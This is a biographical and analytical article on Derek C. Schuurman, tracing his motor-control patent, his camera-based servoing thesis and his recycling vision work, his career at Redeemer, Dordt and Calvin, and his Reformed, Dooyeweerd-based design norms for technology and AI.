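# Derek C. Schuurman: from electrical engineering to Christian scholarship on computing and AI

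## Engineering education, industry work and the McMaster doctorate

Derek C. Schuurman is a Canadian electrical engineer who became a computer scientist and a writer on Christianity and technology. According to Calvin University's *Derek C. Schuurman*, he is professor and chair of computer science at Calvin, a Christian university in Grand Rapids, Michigan, and directs its Center for Faith and Technology. He wrote *Shaping a Digital World* (2013) and, with Ethan Brue and Steven VanderLeest, *A Christian Field Guide to Technology for Engineers and Designers* (2022). Much of his writing since 2019 is about artificial intelligence (AI).

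After earning two degrees in electrical engineering at the University of Waterloo, in Ontario, Schuurman began his career in industry, working as an engineer through at least part of the 1990s. A book on circuit simulation and a first patent application date from 1997, and a second application dates from November 1999. His doctoral thesis at McMaster University, in Hamilton, Ontario, is dated April 2003. He must have begun teaching full-time at Redeemer College, also in Ontario, at about that time, because he counts 2023 as the end of his twentieth year in higher education. He then spent a year as a visiting professor at Dordt College in Sioux Center, Iowa, before moving to Calvin. Neither his own pages nor Calvin's gives years for the Waterloo degrees or the engineering jobs.

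In *Derek Schuurman's biography*, Schuurman places his upbringing in the Reformed, neo-Calvinist tradition, among Dutch immigrants to Canada who believed that faith "ought to inform every square inch". The Reformed tradition is the branch of Protestantism that goes back to the sixteenth-century reformer John Calvin. Neo-Calvinism is a Dutch movement within it, begun by the theologian and politician Abraham Kuyper, whose followers hold that faith bears on every area of life, including science and technology.

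### Waterloo and the motion-control industry

As a teenager in a northern suburb of Toronto, Schuurman built small circuits, got a ham radio licence and bought a Sinclair ZX81, a home computer with one kilobyte of memory. Electrical engineering was "kind of an obvious next step", he recalls in Purpose Nation's *Dr. Derek Schuurman*, an interview for a podcast aimed at Christians in science and technology. Calvin University's *Derek Schuurman* lists his Waterloo degrees as a bachelor's and a master's of applied science.

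*Derek Schuurman*, Schuurman's page about his industry experience, lists four employers from his years as a co-op student. At IBM in Toronto, he worked in both the software laboratory and the manufacturing plant. He also worked in manufacturing test engineering at Hewlett-Packard in Waterloo, in projection systems at Electrohome in Kitchener, and in the telecommunications department of the Canadian Coast Guard.

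After graduating, Schuurman was a design engineer at SRE Controls and a senior engineer and project manager at Agile Systems. He worked mostly on embedded systems for motion control. An embedded system is a computer built into a device, such as an electric motor drive, to control it. He designed circuit boards and wrote software in what he calls a cubicle farm, where he began to ask what his faith had to do with the work.

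Schuurman says he worked as an engineer for about nine years. The record of his first patent shows that he assigned the invention to Agile Systems on a 1997 application, which confirms his connection with that company but not when it began or ended. If he left industry around 2000, he would have started his first job in the early 1990s, but that is a guess, and his work and doctoral study may have overlapped.

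In 1997 Springer published *PSpice Simulation of Power-Electronics Circuits*, which Schuurman wrote with R. S. Ramshaw. PSpice is a program that computes how a circuit will behave. Power electronics deals with circuits that switch and convert electric power, such as motor drives. Schuurman's first patent is in the same field.

### One resistor for three phases

Schuurman is the sole inventor on US patent 5874818, which concerns measuring current in a motor controller. The motor has three windings, or phases, each connected to the midpoint of a pair of electronic switches. The controller feeds the windings from a direct-current supply through these six switches. Closing the upper switch in one pair and the lower switch in another sends current in through one winding and out through a second. The controller turns the motor by using the six such combinations in sequence.

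Within each combination, the controller also switches the supply rapidly on and off, a technique called pulse width modulation. The supply drives the motor during the "on" part of the cycle, and the motor freewheels during the "off" part. The share of the cycle spent driving, called the duty cycle, sets the average voltage.

Schuurman begins *Method and apparatus for sensing load current in a motor controller* with two reasons a controller has to know the current. First, current control is usually the system's inner loop, in which the controller measures the current and adjusts the duty cycle accordingly. The speed and position loops depend on this working reliably. Second, measuring the current is a first step in detecting a short circuit and so protecting the switches.

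The cheapest current sensor is a resistor, whose voltage is proportional to the current through it, but engineers tended to rule it out. Schuurman treats a February 1997 article by Konopoka and Twitchell as typical. They assumed that every phase would need its own resistor, and the high voltages between phases would then make it hard to isolate the measuring electronics. They chose closed-loop Hall effect transducers instead, which detect the magnetic field that a current produces. These work well, but they are relatively expensive and a controller needs at least two.

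Schuurman took the resistor out of the phases and put a single one between the power supply and the bank of switches. The current that drives the windings has to pass through it, whichever windings are in use, so one cheap part measures each phase in turn. But the resistor carries the driving current for only part of each switching cycle. When the motor freewheels, its current keeps flowing, but in the simpler switching scheme it flows round a loop inside the bank of switches that bypasses the resistor. A reading taken then would be zero even though the motor still carried a large current.

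The circuit therefore samples at the right moment and remembers the result:

1. The switches connect the motor to the supply, and the driving current flows through the resistor.
2. A signal derived from the one that operates the main switches closes a small sampling switch. This connects a capacitor across the resistor, and the capacitor charges towards the resistor's voltage.
3. The sampling switch opens before the reading becomes invalid. The capacitor keeps its voltage through the freewheeling period, because the amplifier behind it draws almost no charge.
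4. A converter turns the amplified voltage into a number for the microprocessor, which already knows the motor's direction and can give the current its correct sign.

Schuurman adds that the parts should be chosen so that the shortest permissible driving period roughly equals the capacitance multiplied by the resistance of the closed sampling switch. In that time, a capacitor completes only about 63% of the change to its final voltage. This is enough because the motor's current changes slowly from one cycle to the next, so the capacitor's voltage needs to change only slightly. Sampling is too slow for detecting short circuits, so a separate comparator monitors the voltage on the resistor directly.

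The other patent, for a bus bar heat sink, dates from 2001 and names Schuurman and two co-inventors. According to the abstract in the European Patent Office's *Bus bar heat sink* (2003), it covers a set of metal conductors that carry current to electronic components and draw heat away from them. A layer between the conductors and the heat sink conducts heat but not electricity.

### Cameras in place of an encoder

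By his own account, Schuurman left industry because he felt called to teach, and the doctorate was his way into teaching. David Capson supervised the research, which was close to Schuurman's old job. A motor drive normally gets the position of its shaft from an encoder, a sensor mounted on the shaft. In his thesis, *Direct Visual Servoing Using Network-Synchronized Cameras*, Schuurman (2003) removed the encoder from the control loop and set the motor current from camera images alone. Visual servoing means controlling a machine's motion with feedback from cameras, and "direct" means that no other position or velocity sensor is used.

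The obstacle was the low frame rate of standard video cameras. At the time they delivered 60 images a second, one every 16.7 milliseconds, and the controller had no new measurement of the moving arm between images. Schuurman addressed this by having several ordinary cameras take turns. Four cameras, synchronised over a network so that each captured its image a quarter of an interval after the last, gave 240 samples a second, or one every 4.2 milliseconds. Each image still took time to capture, process and send, so the controller always received slightly outdated measurements, and its software had to allow for the delay.

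Each camera had its own computer, which extracted a position from the image and sent it over a 100-megabit Ethernet network to a master computer. Ordinary Ethernet does not guarantee when a message will arrive, so Schuurman developed several techniques to make the timing predictable. He calculated that the network could in theory support 826 cameras. At 60 images a second from each camera, that would be nearly 50,000 measurements a second, or one every 20 microseconds. He recognised that the master computer would run out of processor time with far fewer cameras.

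The system used principal component analysis, a statistical method for describing data with fewer numbers, to turn an image into a position. Quick (2003) explains the method in detail in *Robust Position Measurement In Visual Eigenspace*, a McMaster thesis completed a month earlier under the same supervisor. An image of 40,000 pixels is a list of 40,000 brightness values, but images of one object in neighbouring positions are very similar, so most of that list is redundant. From a set of training images, the computer calculates the patterns that account for most of the variation between them. These patterns are the eigenvectors e of the images' covariance matrix C, the solutions of Ce = λe with the largest values of λ. Multiplying an image x by one pattern, pixel by pixel, and adding up the results gives a coefficient, y = xᵀe. About twenty of these coefficients can represent the whole image.

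To find the position, the system computes the coefficients of each new image and looks for the closest match among the stored coefficients of training images taken at known positions. For a robot with one joint, the stored coefficients are points along a curve, and each point on the curve corresponds to an angle of the arm.

Every coefficient depends on the entire image, so an obstruction in one corner, such as a hand, changes them all. Quick divided the image into sections, detected the blocked ones and left them out. Schuurman kept the whole image and measured how far its coefficients lay from the stored curve. This distance is small when the view is clear and larger when it is obstructed. He showed that the distance is statistically related to the error in the position, so the system can estimate how unreliable a camera is without knowing what is in front of it.

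That estimate goes into a Kalman filter, a standard procedure for combining a prediction with noisy measurements. In its simplest form, the new estimate is the prediction plus K times the difference between measurement and prediction, where K = P/(P + R), P is the uncertainty of the prediction and R is the uncertainty of the measurement. If P and R are equal, K is one half. If a blocked camera makes R nine times as large as P, K falls to one tenth, so the camera has little influence without the system having to exclude it. The filter also models the delay between capturing an image and using it.

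In the experiment, the arm's rise time, a measure of how quickly it responds to a command for a new position, was 190 milliseconds, which Schuurman found was close to its performance with an ordinary encoder. The arm also held its position steadily when he completely blocked some of the cameras or partly blocked all of them. A first account, *Direct visual servoing using network-synchronized cameras and Kalman filter*, appeared in 2002. The journal version, Schuurman and Capson's *Robust Direct Visual Servo Using Network-Synchronized Cameras*, followed in *IEEE Transactions on Robotics and Automation* in 2004.

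These are good results for a very simple robot. The test machine was a single link turning on a motor, whereas an industrial arm has several joints. The cameras only had to recognise that link, in a scene from which the system already had training images. Quick names the steep growth in training images with each added dimension of movement as the main difficulty in extending the method, and more cameras would not have solved it.

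### What "machine learning" meant

Later biographies, such as the International Society for Science and Religion's *Dr. Derek Schuurman*, describe the doctoral work in robotics and computer vision as "using machine learning", a phrase that does not appear in the thesis abstract. The description is fair if it is not taken to mean today's AI. Many vision systems of the period relied on features that an engineer had chosen by hand, such as edges and corners. Schuurman's system learned in the sense that it derived its features from example images, which gave it a compact description of one scene. It used no deep neural network and could not have recognised an object outside its training images.

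Over the following years, Schuurman's research moved to a different kind of learning, classifying images. The bibliography dblp lists a 2009 paper he wrote with a co-author named Ubbens on detecting obstacles with a support vector machine, a program that learns from labelled examples where to draw the boundary between two classes. Schuurman also applied the technique to recycling, to separate plastic bottles from polycoat containers, the coated cartons used for drinks. In an early version, Nawrocky, Schuurman and Fortuna classified over 96% of items correctly with one grey-scale camera and a modest number of training images. They used only each image's histogram, a count of the pixels at each brightness level. A histogram doesn't record where the pixels are, so it hardly matters if a bottle is upside down or crushed.

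*Towards Real-Time Sorting of Recyclable Goods Using Support Vector Machines*, a 2011 conference paper by Bryan House, Capson and Schuurman, brought this method closer to a working sorting line. In his 2011 thesis, *Real Time Sorting of Plastic Recyclables Using an FPGA based SVM*, which Capson and Schuurman supervised, House ran the method on a configurable chip. The system first had to group regions of the picture into whole containers while keeping up with the video, and it reached a recognition rate of 93%. Schuurman has said that he saw the recycling work as a way to help steward the earth.

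In the Purpose Nation interview, from the late 2010s, Schuurman described the computer vision of his graduate years as notoriously fragile. If the lighting changed, something blocked the view or the camera's calibration shifted, "things would just fall apart". He said that if anyone had asked the McMaster lab whether cars would one day use computer vision to drive themselves through ordinary streets, its members would probably have laughed and called it "next to impossible". Research from the time supports his account, though memory can exaggerate such contrasts. He had needed a statistical theory of blocked views to keep a single robot link steady, and Quick wrote in 2003 that eigenspace methods perform poorly when the illumination differs from that of the training images. By Schuurman's estimate, successful autonomous vehicles were in use about ten years later.

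## Teaching at Redeemer, Dordt and Calvin

Schuurman began teaching at Redeemer University College, now Redeemer University, a Christian liberal arts institution in Ancaster, Ontario. He led its computer science department from 2003 until Redeemer closed it in a restructuring that began in 2014. He taught at Dordt in 2015–16 and has been at Calvin since autumn 2017.

Schuurman was first an assistant professor at Redeemer. In *Comment* magazine, he described his work as teaching how computers operate, how to program them and how they "ought to be used responsibly". A publisher's biography, ReadHowYouWant's *Schuurman, Derek C*, later lists him as associate professor and department chair there, and as a licensed professional engineer in Ontario. In *Shaping a Digital World*, a review of Schuurman's 2013 book in the theological journal *Themelios*, Anderson mistakenly calls him an associate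 professor at McMaster and credits him with "a unique authority" for that reason. Schuurman earned his doctorate at McMaster, but his professorship was at Redeemer.

### How the Redeemer post ended

In his biography, Schuurman writes only that after some years at Redeemer "we found ourselves facing change". Redeemer has given more detail about what happened.

Redeemer's enrolment fell from 949 full-time and part-time students in 2012 to just over 700 in autumn 2015. David Zietsma, the vice president for marketing and enrolment, gave four reasons in Redeemer University College's *I Heard Redeemer is in Trouble* (2015). Ontario had fewer people of university age, many of them thought a liberal arts degree was a poor investment, community colleges had begun to offer degrees in applied subjects, and families who had once supported Christian education were less convinced that they needed it. Because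 Redeemer depended heavily on tuition fees, it released nine staff and faculty members during 2014–15. According to The Banner's *Redeemer University President Steps Down* (2016), it was still struggling with its operating budget in mid-2016, when its board of governors announced that the president was stepping down.

Redeemer closed its computer science department in the same restructuring. Dropping computing might seem odd, since two of Zietsma's four reasons concern students who wanted a more practical education. Redeemer did not explain the choice in either of its public statements.

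In the second statement, *Board Apologizes to Dr. Derek Schuurman* (2017), Redeemer University College's board of governors apologized and acknowledged that the university had told Schuurman in 2014 that he would spend a year at Dordt and then return to head a new programme in information systems. The programme never started, and in 2016 Redeemer eliminated his position. Karl Veldkamp, who chaired the board at the time of the apology, said that the governors had considered this good stewardship of money but had "failed to fully account for the commitments made to Dr. Schuurman". Schuurman welcomed the apology and said he still strongly supported the university's founding mission. This is only Redeemer's account, but it is easier to believe because Redeemer admits fault.

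This account fits the dates of the columns Schuurman wrote for a Canadian Christian newspaper, which Calvin University lists in *Christian Courier Columns*. "Facing Change" appeared in March 2015, "Destination Dordt" that June and "Farewell to Dordt College" in June 2016. In the farewell column, he was still looking forward to moving back to Hamilton and to Redeemer, so he probably learned in the second half of 2016 that he had lost the job.

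At Dordt, he taught engineering students. He also expanded a newspaper column on what makes an education Christian into an article, *Approaches to Christian Education* (Schuurman, 2016), in Dordt's journal *Pro Rege*. Neither his biography nor Redeemer's apology accounts for the academic year 2016–17. His figure of twenty years of teaching by 2023 implies that he took no year off, but he may have rounded it.

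### A processor, a course book and an offline server

Much of Schuurman's technical work since the doctorate has been for students. In 2013 he published a paper on the step-by-step design and simulation of a simple CPU at SIGCSE, a conference on computer science education. A CPU, or central processing unit, is the part of a computer that carries out instructions. A finished chip is far too complicated for a beginner to take apart, but a basic processor needs only a few kinds of component:

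1. An arithmetic unit takes two numbers and adds, subtracts or compares them.
2. Registers, which are small and very fast stores, hold the numbers in use.
3. A control unit reads the next instruction from memory and activates the other components in the right order.

To add two numbers, the control unit connects two registers to the arithmetic unit, selects addition and sends the result to a register. In a simulation, students can pause after each step and see which values have changed. They can also test each component before connecting it to the next, which makes faults easier to find. In 2024 Schuurman published a tribute in the IEEE's *Computer* magazine to the Z80, the processor in the Sinclair ZX81 he had owned as a teenager.

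His course book, *Exploring Computer Science with the Raspberry Pi* (2023–2025), uses an inexpensive computer on a single small circuit board. He released the book under a Creative Commons licence, so other teachers can copy it for free.

The Raspberry Pi is also the basis of ARCHIE Pi, open-source software that, according to Calvin University, delivers educational content in remote places with no internet access. An offline server stores web pages on a machine in the building, and pupils' browsers request them over a local network instead of from a distant server. Pupils can open only what someone has loaded in advance, and the material goes out of date unless someone replaces it.

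An older Calvin profile of Schuurman lists "computing education in the majority world" among his academic interests. In 2015 he published an article on introducing open-source software and the Raspberry Pi to schools in developing nations, and he has written columns about taking the device to Nicaragua and Zambia. He has also written small programs for his own pursuits, including one that maps digital ham radio contacts and one that helps authors index a book.

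### The case for a liberal arts core

Schuurman says his years at Redeemer convinced him that computing students, too, need a solid liberal arts core, meaning the courses all students take whatever their main subject. These typically include philosophy, history, literature and, at a Christian college, theology. He wrote a column on the subject in 2021, and readers can piece together his reasons from his talks and interviews.

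Schuurman starts from the claim that technology is not neutral. In a November 2018 talk, he argued that people use tools without considering how the tools affect them, according to *Talk discusses discerning artificial intelligence from Christian worldview*, a report in the student newspaper Calvin Chimes. He quoted a saying that people shape their tools and the tools then shape them. The newspaper credited it to the media theorist Marshall McLuhan, although Calvin's website attributes it to John Culkin. In *Farewell to Dordt College*, Schuurman applied the same idea to his engineering students, many of whom would be "at the crossroads of our culture", designing things that shape how other people live.

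If that is right, a designer has to judge whether a product will be good for people, which a programming course does not teach. Schuurman told the student newspaper that "What does it mean to be human?" is one of philosophy's primary questions and that answering it takes more than one discipline. In *Connecting Bytes and Christian Beliefs*, published in Christian Scholar's Review, he draws on the philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre's related point that people cannot know what they ought to do until they know what story they belong to. For Schuurman that story is the Bible's, so the core has to include theology as well as ethics.

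The argument applies to other students too. In the 2018 talk, he said that computer scientists should not be the only ones deciding what kind of world people live in, because everyone has a stake in it. To have a say in how a hospital uses software, a historian or a nurse needs some understanding of computing.

Calvin answers the objection that each philosophy course takes the place of a technical one by pointing out that its computing and engineering degrees are both accredited by ABET, an outside body that checks such programmes against professional standards. Keith Vander Linden, then chair of computer science, cited this as evidence that the degrees were solid, but said that the integration of Reformed faith set them apart. Accreditation is good evidence that students still learn enough engineering. It is harder to tell whether the core makes them more responsible engineers, since that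 would require comparing graduates who took a core with graduates who did not, and Schuurman argues from principle rather than from such a comparison. Redeemer, by contrast, defended the liberal arts in 2015 partly by pointing to graduates' incomes.

Calvin has since organised its teaching along similar lines. In 2026 it combined its engineering and computer science programmes in a new School of Engineering and Computer Science. Calvin argues in the Christian Reformed Church's *Calvin University Launches School of Engineering and Computer Science* that people who design new technologies need wisdom and a sense of responsibility as well as technical expertise. In a WGVU News (2026) broadcast, it promised that technical training would "never be disconnected" from learning to live well with others.

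### Calvin and the Center for Faith and Technology

When he arrived at Calvin, Schuurman told colleagues of his "dream for a Center for Faith and Technology". The university already had eleven centers and institutes, on subjects such as worship, business and writing, and he thought it had the philosophers and theologians to support one on technology. Gayle Ermer, who chaired the engineering department, told Calvin Chimes that her department had been "incubating" the idea for a long time, but that a draft proposal took shape only after Schuurman joined the faculty.

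Schuurman and Ermer drafted the proposal for the center together. They wanted it to provide "an academic, public, credible and Christian voice on technology issues". It would connect the university's computer scientists and engineers with its philosophers, social scientists and humanities scholars. Schuurman also wanted it to serve churches and work with other organisations through publications, podcasts, conferences and talks. Members of both departments reviewed the proposal, and the two professors submitted it to the dean and the provost. The newspaper article is undated, but Ermer spoke of progress over "the last few years" since Schuurman's arrival, so it was probably written in 2019 or later.

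Calvin does not give an approval date in its public descriptions of the work. Schuurman's university profile did not mention the Center in December 2025. By October 2026, his own page listed him as its director, and he had also succeeded Vander Linden as department chair. This suggests that the Center became official, or that he took charge of it, between those dates, though university profiles often lag behind events.

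In mid-2026 Calvin's website had a small page on the Center's subject, *Faith and Technology*, with Ermer and Schuurman as the two contacts. It offered faculty papers and recorded talks and interviews. Calvin also planned a searchable collection of annotated books, articles, podcasts and conference proceedings, and part of such a collection was already online in May. Its entry for Ebsworth and Schuurman's *About Shaping A Digital World* (2020), a magazine review of Schuurman's book, has a short summary and subject tags, such as "abstraction" and "technicism", that help readers find other works on the same theme. The Center's most visible activity so far has been public events and publishing, as Schuurman had hoped, although Calvin presents the 2026 conference on AI as the university's own event, not specifically the Center's.

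Outside Calvin, Schuurman is a fellow of the American Scientific Affiliation, an association of Christians in the sciences, and book reviews editor of its journal, *Perspectives on Science and Christian Faith*. The International Society for Science and Religion lists him as a fellow, and the Kirby Laing Centre, a British centre for Christian scholarship, lists him as an associate fellow. He advises AI and Faith, a group that brings religious perspectives to debates about AI. He is also a senior member of the IEEE, the main professional body for electrical engineers, and a member of the Association for Computing Machinery. The Association of Christians in the Mathematical Sciences chose him as its Brabenec Lecturer for 2023–24.

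### The Wisdom in the Age of AI conference

Schuurman helped organize a conference on AI that Calvin held from 8 to 10 October 2026. More than 650 people attended, and over 150 presenters spoke in sessions alongside the main talks. Two international associations, the Council for Christian Colleges & Universities and the International Network for Christian Higher Education, co-sponsored it.

Calvin University's *Wisdom in the Age of AI Conference 2026* describes a programme with six tracks: education, church, business, health care, the arts, and STEM. The questions were often practical, such as whether AI could help a small firm's employees as well as its profits, in the business track, and what part, if any, AI should play in preaching, in the church track. University presidents and provosts had their own invitation-only forum. The main speakers included Rosalind Picard, who studies computing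 and emotion at MIT, the Christian author Andy Crouch, and Israel Soong, deputy director of the CIA's Office of Artificial Intelligence.

In *Wisdom in the Age of AI*, an article for the religious magazine *First Things*, Spiegel (2026) called the event "well conceived, astutely organized, and seamlessly run". He found the main talks consistently rich and the smaller sessions uneven. Speakers held a healthy variety of views on AI's benefits and dangers, but he was troubled by "widespread resignation" and little willingness to question whether people should be using AI so routinely.

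In Spiegel's most striking example, a presenter asked about seventy people how many of them kept generative AI out of their writing, and seven raised a hand. Spiegel was surprised that so many Christian scholars and professionals used it, given the biblical ethic of honesty and the restrictions that many journals impose. He acknowledged that the room might not have been representative. The question also didn't distinguish between asking a chatbot to check a paragraph and having it write the whole article, and using AI is dishonest only if the writer hides it or breaks a publisher's rules. Still, the result supports his narrower point that AI had become normal for most people in that room. He was more disturbed by a speaker who called AI her "writing partner" and by another who presented using AI as a spiritual director as a balanced position.

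Spiegel also counted five theologians with doctorates and no biblical scholars among the more than 150 speakers, though almost every other major discipline was represented. He thought this was strange for a conference about wisdom, since Christians look for wisdom in Scripture and these are the scholars trained to interpret it.

The programme did include theological questions. The Calvin Institute of Christian Worship sponsored the church track, which had six 90-minute sessions of papers, and a panel on ministry was on the main stage on the Saturday morning. Calvin had also advertised Paolo Benanti, a Catholic theologian who advises the Vatican on AI, as a main speaker, but Spiegel does not list him among those who spoke. The complaint about biblical scholars still stands. The choice of tracks may partly explain the gap, because five of the six were for fields in which people use AI at work,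 and even the church track emphasised ministry over the study of texts.

Neither Schuurman nor Calvin appears to have replied in print. Spiegel criticizes the choice of speakers and the attitudes he met among attendees, not Schuurman or his views on AI.

Schuurman is now editing a related book, *Christian Wisdom for the Age of AI*, which IVP Academic expects to publish in July 2027. The areas named in its subtitle (education, health care, vocation, culture and the church) closely match the conference tracks.

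## How Reformed thought shaped the books on technology

Schuurman's books on technology grew out of a question he had asked in his cubicle about what faith had to do with his work. His upbringing had convinced him that it mattered, but he did not know how to apply it to a motor drive. At Waterloo he had taken almost nothing but technical courses, and although he belonged to a Reformed student group, questions of belief seldom came up in class. In the Purpose Nation interview, he warns of a "dualistic" outlook that separates church and private devotions from work and study, and his books try to join the two.

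Schuurman encountered most of the ideas he draws on after leaving industry. In *On Kuyper and Technology* (2020), he says that as an engineer he knew little of Kuyper beyond the slogan that Christ claims every square inch of human life. He began to read further as a new professor at Redeemer, where relating faith to computing was part of the job. He credits *Creation Regained* (1985, revised 2005), a short introduction to the neo-Calvinist worldview by his Redeemer colleague Al Wolters, with helping him connect his faith to his technical work. In a 2022 Beatrice Institute podcast interview (*transcript for Episode 56*), he calls himself "a user and not a developer" of theology and philosophy. This is a fair description, since most of the ideas in his books come from other people and he applies them to computing.

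### The biblical story in four steps

*Shaping a Digital World* (2013) opens with a question that the Christian writer Tertullian asked in about AD 200, "What does Athens have to do with Jerusalem?" Tertullian thought that Greek philosophy had little to offer the faith. Schuurman lets Athens stand for culture in general and asks what bytes have to do with Christian beliefs. Because the Bible never mentions computers, he asks where computing belongs in the Bible's whole story rather than looking for single verses to apply to it. He divides that story into creation, fall, redemption and new creation.

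Schuurman believes creation includes possibilities that people have yet to develop. In his view, God made a world in which silicon can switch a current, and the command in Genesis to fill the earth covers developing such possibilities as well as raising families. Technology would therefore have arisen even if people had never sinned. Schuurman disagrees on this point with the French sociologist Jacques Ellul, who traced technology to the fall.

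The fall, humanity's turn away from God, added nothing new to the world; sin is "like a parasite" on good things, Schuurman writes, borrowing the image from Wolters. The builders of the Tower of Babel did nothing wrong by making bricks, but they wanted to reach heaven and make a name for themselves. Schuurman sees the same ambition in technicism, the belief that technology can solve every human problem. He took the word from Egbert Schuurman, a Dutch philosopher, engineer and senator.

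Schuurman's first instinct was to blame software bugs on sin, but he now thinks that even a sinless programmer could not write a million lines of code without a mistake, because people are finite. He does blame sin for the harm done by the Therac-25, a radiation machine whose faulty software gave several patients overdoses, because he attributes such harm to careless design and testing. He says people should accept their limits and fight their failings. This distinction can help a software team plan for errors without excusing negligence. But harmful bugs could occur even without sin, since a careful team can also miss a dangerous error.

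Schuurman argues that redemption extends to technology because, in the letter to the Colossians, God reconciles "all things" to himself through Christ. He concludes that engineers have a part in this work and should turn technology back towards serving God and neighbour.

The last step, the new creation, limits what engineers can hope to achieve. The Bible begins in a garden and ends in a city, and in the prophet Micah's vision people beat their swords into ploughshares. Schuurman would not be surprised to find computers in the renewed world, but God, not engineers, will bring that world about. He says technology is neither villain nor savior. This follows from Wolters's account of evil as a misuse of good things, in which created things are not to blame for evil and cannot put the world right.

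### Structure, direction and the neutral tool

Wolters's terms for this are structure, which is what a thing is by creation, and direction, which is whether people turn it towards God's purposes or away from them. Schuurman's bluntest example is internet pornography, which misdirects computing and human sexuality, both good in structure. He therefore asks in which direction people are turning technology, and thinks it is a mistake to ask whether technology is good or bad.

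Schuurman argues that technology is not neutral, and he also uses this claim to argue for the liberal arts. He is responding to engineers who assume that a device is just a tool and that only its users can do right or wrong with it, a view known as instrumentalism. To counter it, he draws on the media critics Neil Postman and Marshall McLuhan. Postman wrote that every tool has a built-in bias towards seeing and valuing some things over others. McLuhan argued that a medium such as television affects people more than any programme shown on it. Schuurman's own best example is the car. Cities grew up around it, so people, including those who never chose to drive, now live, work, shop and worship in separate places.

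These two ideas fit together less easily than Schuurman implies. If people can turn a good thing to good or bad ends, it sounds much like a neutral tool. He quotes Kuyper's remark that a swindler uses the telegraph just as an honest customer does, but that suggests the telegraph serves both equally well. Separating the possibility of a technology from the finished product reconciles the two ideas. The possibility of sending signals along a wire belongs to creation, but people design each telegraph network, and their choices, including its prices and routes, give it a direction before anyone uses it.

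Steven VanderLeest, then an engineering professor at Calvin, raised a related worry in *Two Tales of Technology* (2014), a Books & Culture review that covered Schuurman's book. Schuurman had called technology "value-laden", which VanderLeest thought readers might take to mean that tools make moral choices. He preferred "biased", because designers build in both the values they intend and others they do not notice. In a book he later wrote with Schuurman, VanderLeest said that computers have no moral agency but carry their designers' biases.

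Derek Schuurman also rejects determinism, the belief that technology develops by its own force and people can only follow. He shares Ellul's fear of a society that seeks efficiency in everything, but he insists that people remain free and responsible. Egbert Schuurman had already made the theological objection that Ellul, by describing people as slaves of technology, left no room for deliverance. Derek Schuurman adds the practical objection that people can change open-source software if they dislike where it is going.

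### From Dooyeweerd's aspects to design norms

Schuurman takes his standards for judging which direction is right from the Dutch philosopher Herman Dooyeweerd (1894–1977). Dooyeweerd held that everything has many aspects, none of which can be reduced to another, and he eventually listed fifteen. A laptop, for example, has a number of parts, takes up space and obeys the laws of physics, but it also costs money, carries messages and belongs to someone. The lower aspects, such as number and motion, have laws that nobody can break, while the higher aspects have norms that people ought to follow but can ignore.

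Schuurman's more direct source is *Responsible Technology* (1986), written by a team of Christian scholars and edited by Stephen Monsma. He adapted its definition of technology as a cultural activity in which people respond to God with freedom and responsibility, and he followed its use of Dooyeweerd. Schuurman's 2013 book has eight norms. The examples below come from his slides and a 2013 review by the philosopher Douglas Groothuis.

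| Aspect | Norm | Example in computing |
|---|---|---|
| Historical | Fit the culture and preserve what is good | Software that suits an organisation's staff |
| Lingual | Communicate clearly | Error messages that explain the fault |
| Social | Be courteous | Good manners online |
| Economic | Use money, materials and people well | Less electronic waste |
| Aesthetic | Seek "delightful harmony" | Tools that are pleasing to use |
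| Juridical | Do justice | Privacy and fair access to computers |
| Ethical | Care for people | Devices for people with disabilities |
| Faith | Be dependable, and put ultimate trust in God | Software people can use safely |

Schuurman described seven norms in 2017, and the 2022 book has nine, one for each of Dooyeweerd's higher aspects. The difference matters little in practice, because he treats the norms as overlapping ways of loving God and neighbour.

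### Sorting bottles and recognising faces

In the Purpose Nation interview, Schuurman compared two uses of computer vision, his own field. One was his recycling work, and the other was facial recognition that invades people's privacy. Both kinds of system can learn from example images to tell one thing from another. In his terms, they share a structure, but people have pointed them in different directions.

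On this view, an engineer need not give up computer vision just because governments use it for surveillance, since the possibility of computer vision is itself good. But the developer of a surveillance system shares responsibility for it with its users.

Other questions remain open. A sorting machine saves materials but may also put people out of work, and Schuurman's economic and ethical norms cover those workers too. Calling facial recognition "privacy-invading" prejudges it, since much the same technique can unlock its owner's phone, find a kidnapped child in a crowd or record who attended a protest. When the child is missing, care favours the search, but justice includes the privacy of everyone else in the crowd. Schuurman gives no rule for weighing justice against care.

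Small technical choices can also affect the direction. For its early sorting system, Schuurman's team chose brightness histograms, which could distinguish a bottle from a carton but would be almost useless for identifying a person. The team chose them for technical reasons, but an engineer could also choose them to protect the workers beside the machine.

### What the later works add

*Technology and the Biblical Story* (2017) began as a chapel talk at Bethel University in Minnesota and is the shortest full statement of the framework. Schuurman adds recent writing on automation, especially Nicholas Carr's argument that a machine that takes over part of a job also changes the rest of it, and tends to turn people from actors into observers. He also warns that the Christian worldview his own approach relies on is not enough, because devices shape people through habit. His remedies are also habits,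 such as fasting and a weekly day of rest.

In the 2020 article, Schuurman discusses Kuyper's own ideas, starting with one he disagrees with. Jesus told his disciples that they would do "greater things" than he had done, and Kuyper speculated that this meant science and technology, which help thousands of people where a miracle helped one. Schuurman is uncomfortable with this idea and attributes it to the optimism of Kuyper's time.

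He finds other ideas more useful. One is common grace, the teaching that God gives talents and blessings to believers and unbelievers alike. Kuyper noticed that pubs had electric light and heat while churches were still cold and dim, and Schuurman uses common grace to explain why so many accomplished engineers are not Christians. Another is Kuyper's attack on employers who treated workers as "machines of flesh", which leads Schuurman to suggest that governments may need to protect workers from the effects of automation. He also quotes Kuyper's complaint that the telephone, the telegraph and up to ten mail deliveries a day left people no time to think. Schuurman reads this as support for current worries about smartphones, though it could equally suggest that each generation finds its new devices uniquely distracting.

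*A Christian Field Guide to Technology for Engineers and Designers* (2022) grew out of Schuurman's year at Dordt, where he worked alongside the engineer Ethan Brue. According to Calvin University, Schuurman and Brue invited VanderLeest to a meeting there in March 2016, and the three agreed to write a book for students. VanderLeest wrote the chapters on responsibility and design norms. Brue contributed a history of early electric cars, arguing that they failed partly because buyers wanted the freedom to drive anywhere at any time.

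Schuurman's chapters deal with ethics, idolatry and the future. He accepts professional codes of ethics as "necessary but not sufficient", and he distrusts courses that teach ethics mainly through rare dilemmas, because most choices at work are ordinary. He prefers the theologian N. T. Wright's image of actors who find a lost Shakespeare play without its last act and know the earlier acts well enough to improvise the ending. Schuurman closes the book with letters between Daniel, a young engineer who feels like Dilbert, and his old teacher, Professor van Wijs, whose name contains the Dutch word for "wise".

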